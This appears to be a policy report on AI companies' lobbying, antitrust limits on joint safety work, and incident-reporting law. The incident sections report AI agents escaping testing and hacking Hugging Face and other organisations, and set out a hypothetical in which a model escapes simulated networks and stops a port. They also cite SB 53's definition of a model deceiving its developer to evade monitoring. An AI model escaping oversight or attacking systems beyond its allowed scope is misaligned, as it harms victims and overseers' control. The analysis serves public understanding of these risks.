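The figures below come from US federal filings, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, gives the half-year totals for every company except Meta. Meta's total is the sum of its two quarterly figures, and Microsoft's first-quarter figure is its half-year total minus its second-quarter figure.

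| Company | January–March | April–June | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.3 million | $2.69 million | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.22 million |

Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on lobbying as in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI nearly twice as much, while spending by Google and Microsoft hardly changed. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). It had spent almost the same amount a year earlier, $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

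Totals also depend on who does the counting. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put combined third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The headline of *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, put it at nearly $6 million. For the second quarter, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, at $5.3 million, far more than the Axios figure for Google. One possible reason is double counting, since a company's own report already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income. Subsidiaries may also explain some of the difference.

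The technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying has risen by 55% since 2021, to €151 million, according to a study of the EU register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (AFP, *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, TechCentral.ie, 2026). Meta declared the most of any company, about €10 million. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a Financial Times analysis that found Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with EU officials than any single European company. But companies report their own figures in the register and do not break them down by law, so nobody can tell how much of the €151 million concerned AI.

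American lobbying totals have the same weakness. Meta's filings also cover children's online safety, privacy and energy, so AI may account for only a small part of its $13.1 million. A large total also doesn't prove that a company is getting the policies it wants. Anthropic set a spending record in the quarter when the government's export order led it to switch off its best models, and it may have spent some of that money trying to limit the damage.

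### Reading one filing

Lobbying reports are free to read on the websites of the House and Senate. Each report names the organisation that did the lobbying and gives an amount. A hired firm files its own report and names its client, so a complete search has to look for a company both as a filer and as a client. Anthropic reported $1.6 million for the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier. The increase shows that its lobbying operation is growing rapidly, but the total covers every subject it lobbied on.

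The most useful part of a lobbying report is the list of specific issues, which lobbyists write in their own words under broad official headings such as "Defense". There is no heading for AI. Anthropic listed military procurement, "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy" alongside more routine topics such as export controls and energy permits. Readers who know that the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk will recognise that dispute in the list. The report does not show how much Anthropic spent lobbying on the dispute, or whether it wanted lawmakers to change the law, question officials or just hear its side.

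The filing also names the institutions that the lobbyists contacted, but not the individual officials. In the second quarter, Anthropic's list included the White House and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. The Commerce meetings may have been about something other than the export order, because Commerce imposed the order on 12 June, with less than three weeks of the quarter left.

Each quarterly report lists the lobbyists and any senior government jobs they recently held. Readers can compare reports from several quarters to see when a topic or a former official first appeared.

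One company could ask a senator to add the test on forty simulated networks to the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill on frontier models, while a rival asks her to leave it out. Both could write "H.R. 9925, AI safety" in their lobbying disclosures and report the same spending. To tell the requests apart, an outsider needs a document that contains them, such as a consultation response, a letter or a leaked draft.

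Searching filings by keyword also misses some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady found 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. They warned that this was an undercount, because a lobbyist who worked on data centres might have written only "energy infrastructure". But many of the 3,570 spent most of their time on other subjects.

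### The EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Time magazine revealed OpenAI's early lobbying in Brussels using documents it obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. In 2022, EU governments and legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties. That September, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not itself a high-risk system, though customers could use it for high-risk purposes.

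Time published the paper in June 2023, while Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. He had said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but had withdrawn the remark two days later. The final Act set separate duties for general-purpose models instead of treating them all as high-risk. OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

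Altman's public statements may have been consistent with the paper, because he mainly wanted strict rules for future systems much more powerful than GPT-3. But people who heard only his speeches would not have known that OpenAI was also asking for lighter rules on the product it was selling.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping and would hold back European industry. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws.

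The Commission's draft tied the new start dates to when standards and other guidance became available, with a final deadline in case they never did. Governments and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates.

| Duties | Original start | What the companies asked for | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Two-year pause | August 2025, unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | August 2026 | Two-year pause | December 2027 |
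| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Two-year pause | August 2028 |

The final law also gave medium-sized companies some of the relief that the Act had offered only to small ones. The companies' letter had not requested a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, but legislators added one.

The companies thus got a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models. The letter may have helped, but the Commission had its own reason to delay because the technical standards were late. The delay most directly harms people such as job applicants, who must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection against a badly tested program.

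Frontier developers gained less from the Omnibus than one might expect from the size of their lobbying budgets. Their duties as makers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although developers that also sell high-risk products benefit from the delay.

### The contest over state laws

In the United States, the main dispute has been over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these state laws. Minkin (2025), writing for the campaign group Issue One, counted $36 million in federal lobbying by eight technology companies in the first half of that year and described the ban as heavily backed by the industry. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The $36 million also covered lobbying on many other subjects, so we can't say how much the companies spent supporting the ban.

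In a March 2025 consultation response, OpenAI asked the White House to give developers relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It argued that so many different rules would slow American developers in their competition with China. By 2026 it was instead proposing that states pass similar laws leading to a national standard. OpenAI may have changed its mind, but Congress had by then twice failed to block state laws, so the company may simply have asked for something it was more likely to get.

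After Congress failed a second time, President Trump tried to act without it. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) explains that his December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order could not cancel a state law by itself. By late May, Commerce had not finished its review, due within 90 days, and companies still had to obey the state laws.

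Anthropic publicly took the other side, endorsing California's SB 53 and opposing preemption without a strong federal law. But *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft bill Anthropic gave congressional offices in October would have overridden SB 53. The bill would also have required evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours, but it would have allowed models to be blocked only over risks from bioweapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developers' control. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the bill could make it harder to suspend a dangerous model than it is under current law.

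Anthropic defended the draft as a response to lawmakers' requests and promised to revise it. A company may reasonably accept one federal law in place of several state laws, but California would have lost its law without the strong federal replacement that Anthropic had demanded in its June framework. A quarterly lobbying report would not have revealed this, because it would not have had to mention SB 53 or the threshold for blocking a model. The public learned of it only because someone gave Politico the draft.

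### Campaign money on both sides

Since 2010, American companies and individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to "super PACs", political action committees that may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that, before the November 2026 elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors.

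This money supported different policies. Leading the Future, a campaign backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants one light national framework in place of separate state laws. It had assembled $100 million by April, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, so lobbying reports leave out most of its political spending.

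The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law, was a candidate. Groups linked to Anthropic put about $10 million into supporting him, and Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. It is unclear whether the attacks decided the result, since voters had many other reasons to prefer either candidate. But legislators elsewhere now know that sponsoring an AI bill could attract an expensive campaign from each side.

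Anthropic's donations show that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which wants stronger safeguards, was exaggerating when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The donations also give lawmakers a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic, and Earle reports that some members of Congress think the company wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Voters who want strict rules but distrust every AI company have no donor of comparable size.

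### Companies that use AI

Businesses that buy AI have begun to complain that developers get too much of the government's attention. *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026) reported the launch of America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November. Its members are JPMorgan Chase, General Motors, Pfizer, FedEx, GE Aerospace, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter, they argued that policymakers had so far left companies like theirs out of policy discussions.

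John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave two examples. Developers may have to report an incident to a regulator without telling the businesses that use the model, even though those businesses have to deal with the risk. And if the government suddenly shuts down an unsafe model, that could create new dangers at companies that have built it into critical systems. Anthropic's customers experienced some of this in June, when its newest models went offline.

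Bailey's first example supports a stricter duty on developers, while the second could be used to argue against giving the government a strong power to block models. A rule could deal with both by requiring developers to warn business customers of serious incidents and requiring operators of critical systems to keep a backup that works without the model.

The council would give lawmakers a view from outside the AI industry, but it would still be the view of big business. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying in 2025. Unions, universities and advocacy groups shared the other 18%.

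## Coordinating on safety with competitors under competition law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, but some of the safety measures they propose would require them to act together. Suppose two rivals each find that their newest model takes over twelve of the forty simulated networks. If one spends three months adding safeguards while the other releases at once, the first loses sales and the public still faces a dangerous model. If both wait, neither loses ground to the other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could help prevent a race to the bottom on safety, but that companies may avoid these for fear of breaking competition law.

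Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists because agreements between rivals usually hurt customers. A customer who is unhappy with one developer's slow progress can normally switch to another, but not if all the developers have agreed to slow down. An agreement to delay for safety may also look to an outsider like an agreement to delay to save money on computing.

### The law in the United States and Europe

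Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows development on its own does not violate it. The agreement need not be written, because a court can infer one from what rivals said and did. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Customers who win a lawsuit can recover three times their losses, and the government can prosecute the worst offenders.

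Safety is a weak defence for agreements between competitors under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that rivals cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress can make that exception. Developers defending a joint pause would therefore have the difficult task of showing that it helped competition.

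Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". It allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in the market. Companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement meets all four conditions. If they are wrong, the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, more than three times the AI Act's maximum for the largest developers of general-purpose models.

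American companies have more freedom when they lobby the government together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, rivals can jointly ask for a law even if it would restrict competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can therefore lobby Congress to limit the pace of AI development. The doctrine would not protect a limit they agreed on among themselves while waiting for Congress to act.

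Standards work usually gets favourable treatment because common standards help customers compare products. American courts generally judge it under the rule of reason. Under the European Commission's guidelines, most standards are acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, adoption is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. But companies can still abuse the process. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court later refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many local governments routinely turned the association's code into law.

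### Joint safety work by legal risk

A company's lawyers have to consider what an exchange would reveal and whether it would limit anyone's freedom to compete.

| Joint act | Legal risk | What counsel would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a security flaw | Low | A written scope limited to the flaw and its fix |
| Sharing test methods | Low for published methods, higher for results from unreleased models | Open membership, an agenda and a lawyer at each meeting |
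| Agreeing a common release threshold | High if developers set and enforce it privately | An open standards process, voluntary adoption and separate release decisions |
| Agreeing to pause training | Very high | Legal protection before anyone agrees to anything |

Counsel would want any regular meeting to have an agenda in advance, accurate minutes, and a ban on discussing prices, customers, computing budgets or product plans. If someone mentions a launch date, counsel should stop the discussion. In Europe, a company that stays silent in such a meeting may have to prove that it did not use what it heard.

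Security flaws are the easiest safety problems for competitors to discuss under competition law. If a trick makes one company's model help with a cyberattack, the same trick may work on its rivals' models. Engineers can share the trick and the fix without revealing commercially sensitive information, such as how long the problem delayed the next model. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

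Developers could also share the design of the forty networks, the tools a model gets and the scoring. Results from an unreleased model are more sensitive because they show rivals how capable it is and perhaps how soon it will be released. An independent evaluator could collect the results and publish only a range. Open membership matters because customers might start to demand the test, and a small developer excluded from the group would then struggle to sell its model.

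A release threshold affects customers more directly. If all developers agree not to release a model that takes over more than ten networks, customers cannot buy a model above that limit. The legal risk falls if an open standards body recommends the limit and each company decides separately whether to follow it. But the limit then does less to stop the race between developers, since any of them can ignore it.

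Having an agenda and a lawyer in the room would make little difference to the legality of an agreement to pause training, because the agreement itself limits what the companies produce. A developer can lawfully pause alone and explain why, but it should be careful about publicly offering to pause on the condition that its rivals also pause. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war.

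### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop frontier models and meet the forum's safety criteria can join. This keeps sensitive information within a small group, but leaves out smaller developers whose models may have the same flaws.

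All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Their lawyers had helped to define its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around their safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
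- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The last category needs the most legal care. A warning that models can now help design a dangerous virus could save lives, but it could also reveal to rivals what a company's next product can do. The company could describe the danger and the test that identified it without disclosing how it trained the model or when it plans to release it.

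In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It credited the forum's legal and technical arrangements with "ensuring antitrust compliance". Outsiders can verify little of this because the exchanges are confidential. The forum could publish the number of exchanges in each category and the rules its lawyers apply without revealing any vulnerabilities.

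The members' safety and commercial interests sometimes overlap. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the forum to share information about "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on their models' outputs. Distillation is a safety concern because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens the companies' prices. Sharing technical signs of an attack is fairly safe legally, while a joint decision to refuse certain customers could be an illegal boycott.

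### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models. They are suing on behalf of subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

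The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Musk posted "Dario is right" within about an hour, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support that day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a working group that had met regularly since July, and a statement that month in which executives from three of the companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

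The public replies alone are weak evidence of an agreement. Altman committed OpenAI to the plan's first step, accepting embedded evaluators, which does not limit how fast a model improves. The July statement called on the government to support a global slowdown, so the companies can argue that it was protected lobbying. The working group could matter more, depending on what its members discussed. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or meeting minutes. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can demand them.

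The plaintiffs would also have to prove harm. They argue that subscribers pay the same price for worse models than competition would have produced. If the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, for example, a subscriber would lose $2 a month and could recover three times that, or $6. But they concede that the alleged slowdown had not yet affected any released product. To calculate a loss, an expert would have to estimate how good the missing improvements would have been.

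Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees it as a way to stop a careful company from losing to a careless one, while the plaintiffs see it as rivals protecting one another from competition. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

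By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due in mid-October. The court had not certified the case as a class action and had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Whether safety talks need a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his essay. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework but replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin.

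Both men could be right, because some safety work carries much more legal risk than the rest. Developers can give evaluators access or share security flaws now, while an agreement on the pace of development would need legal protection. The plaintiffs nevertheless use both statements as evidence. According to Stan, they argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accepted the first argument too readily, companies would have a reason not to ask publicly whether their plans were legal.

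Even if the Justice Department granted a "waiver" by telling companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, customers could still sue. Protection from a case like *Buist* generally requires an act of Congress, and Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

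The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of contributors whether existing antitrust law allows competing AI developers to cooperate on safety, or whether agencies need to provide clearer guidance. Most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). The Chamber chose the panel, so their views may not represent those of antitrust experts in general.

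The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and are now working on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked them to create "safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning categories of cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. The Mercatus Center, a research centre with similar views, asked for clearer rules on standards and safety testing. Companies could use such guidance immediately, but it would not bind courts in private lawsuits.

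### Blocked safety work and disguised cartels

It is hard to measure how much safety work competition law prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm comes from projects that companies never start, which leave little evidence. It points to a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. Antitrust concerns may explain that limit, but few companies would want a rival to study an unreleased product anyway. Antitrust agencies could find out whether the law is the main obstacle by approving a plan for joint tests of unreleased models. If the companies still refused, it probably was not.

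There is better evidence that technical cooperation can hide a cartel. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on air pollution to delay the introduction of cleaner technology. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had reached the agreement at technical meetings about cleaning exhaust, and Daimler escaped a fine by revealing it. AI developers could do the same by agreeing to run a common safety test on forty networks and nothing more, so that none of them would have to spend money on a harder test.

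These cases are a good reason to leave decisions about pace to a public authority. Amodei's November essay moved toward this by asking for speed limits in legislation. Developers that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another, and the law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary scheme. But Congress may take years to pass one, and the attack by a swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears could come sooner.

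The Defense Production Act may offer an interim solution. If the president finds a potential threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies. The agreement gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits over what they do under it. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Federal officials chair the meetings at which companies draw up the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition would reasonably work. It is unclear whether a pause in AI training would qualify. If it did, the companies would have to negotiate in front of officials, which is more supervision than Amodei requested but would make it harder to present a commercial deal as a safety measure.

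## Reporting safety incidents and answering regulators

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack prompted calls for slower AI development, and the White House accord followed in September. The attack also showed how little AI developers may have to report, because California officials concluded that the state's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to tell them about it.

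### The first days

When a model gets out of control, counsel has to stop any engineers who want to delete it and wipe the machines it ran on. American courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and can punish it for destroying them. The records include the exact version of the model, its instructions, the log of its actions and any staff messages about earlier warnings. In its public account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the attack, which took the model out of use without destroying it.

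Counsel also has to work out which documents legal privilege will protect. Privilege keeps a lawyer's advice confidential, but it does not cover the underlying facts, so a court can still order the company to hand over its logs. Some companies have a law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping that privilege will cover their report. The bank Capital One tried this after a data theft in 2019, but a federal court ordered it to give the report to the customers suing it. The court found that the bank would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit and had shared it with about fifty employees and four regulators.

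Advice from in-house lawyers has less protection in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that such advice is not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations, and a careful company would assume the same under the AI Act. It is safer to write a factual report that the company expects to hand over and to keep legal advice in a separate document from the start.

The company should notify the victim first, because the victim may still be under attack. Counsel then compares the event with each legal definition of a reportable incident and records the decision, the reasons and the time, because a regulator may later ask when the company knew. Hiding an incident can be a crime. Joe Sullivan, a lawyer who was Uber's security chief, concealed a 2016 data breach from the Federal Trade Commission while the agency was investigating the company. A jury convicted him of obstruction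 in 2022.

### Definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
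4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is broadly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the duty to report covers every frontier developer, including those too small to be subject to the law's other main duties.

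The Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone, so only the fourth definition could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls during a test of their hacking skills, but lawyers could argue over whether that test was designed to provoke deception. The Institute for Law and AI found it "far from clear" that the breach would trigger reporting under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

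New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition and applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with revenue above $500 million. They have 72 hours to report an incident, a period the governor's office described as starting when the developer determines that one occurred. Under the bill that legislators first passed, the period could also start when the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If only a determination counts, a company can postpone its deadline by investigating slowly.

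Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires reports of critical safety incidents. From 2028 it adds a yearly independent audit of large developers. An auditor could search a company's logs for incidents it never reported, which would help enforce the reporting duty.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of harm.

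| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by a model | 5 days |
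| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

The EU reporting periods start when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. Signatories must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

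California has one other way to learn about near misses. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. But an incident will appear in a summary only if the company has included it in an assessment.

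### One incident, three regulators

Suppose the developer that ran the test on forty simulated networks is based in California, earns $2 billion a year and has signed the EU code. On Monday 1 March 2027 it repeats the test on a model already on sale in Europe. The model gets out of the simulated networks and stops the cranes at a Dutch port for a day.

| Date | What happens | What the law requires |
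|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Staff see strange traffic and stop the test | The company must preserve its records |
| 2 March | They trace the traffic to the port and call its security team, which finds that the model copied employees' personal data | The EU code's deadlines start for the company. The port has 72 hours to tell the Dutch data protection authority |
| 4 March | The company sends the AI Office a first report | The two-day deadline applies if the disruption was serious and irreversible |
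| 7 March | | The five-day deadline for a cyberattack passes, but the first report already covers it |
| 10 March | The port tells the company that a falling container injured a worker on 1 March | The event now meets the definition in California and New York |
| 13 March | | New York's deadline |
| 25 March | | California's deadline |
| 1 April | The company is still fixing its test environment | The AI Office must have an update |
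| 15 April | The company resolves the incident | The final EU report is due by 14 June |

One of the company's models had shut down a port, but for nine days the company had no duty to report the incident in California. The duty arose on 10 March because the company learned about the injury that day. The company could have sent all three authorities much the same report on 4 March, and a prudent lawyer would probably recommend that. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but this option does not extend to European reports.

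### Who was told in the summer of 2026

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, and wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been expecting, KQED reported. OpenAI came forward on 21 July and published what it called preliminary findings. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

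On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of those services directly. The next day it announced that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. OpenAI published a fuller technical report on 26 August.

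Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc notes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement and a similar one from Meta came within days of OpenAI's.

On 31 July, a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately informed the Commission about hacks by their AI models before the public learned of them, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In California, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

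OpenAI's dated updates were a sensible way to correct its first account because readers could see what had changed. But they left unclear whether OpenAI had detected the incident on its own. In its July post, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. California later alleged in its lawsuit that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened. These statements could both be true if the security team had noticed something odd without understanding it, or had looked only after Hugging Face called. Even then, the July post would have given readers too favourable a picture of OpenAI's monitoring.

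### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rather than Hugging Face, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September under California's computer-crime law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the non-profit wants a court order against further attacks.

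The group also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny. OpenAI could still win without that defence, because the computer-crime law punishes people who act "knowingly", and the company did not intend its agents to leave the test.

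California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta could base the suit on OpenAI's own safety promises, so he did not need SB 53.

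The complaint also uses what OpenAI told the state. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI may have concealed the others, or most of them may have been minor. The complaint describes the rest of OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

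OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state had singled out the company for problems that other developers share, and that OpenAI had been transparent in trying to understand them (quoted in Farrell 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*). The complaint does name only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be much higher if the court instead counted every customer the company misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, which could cost far more.

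### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

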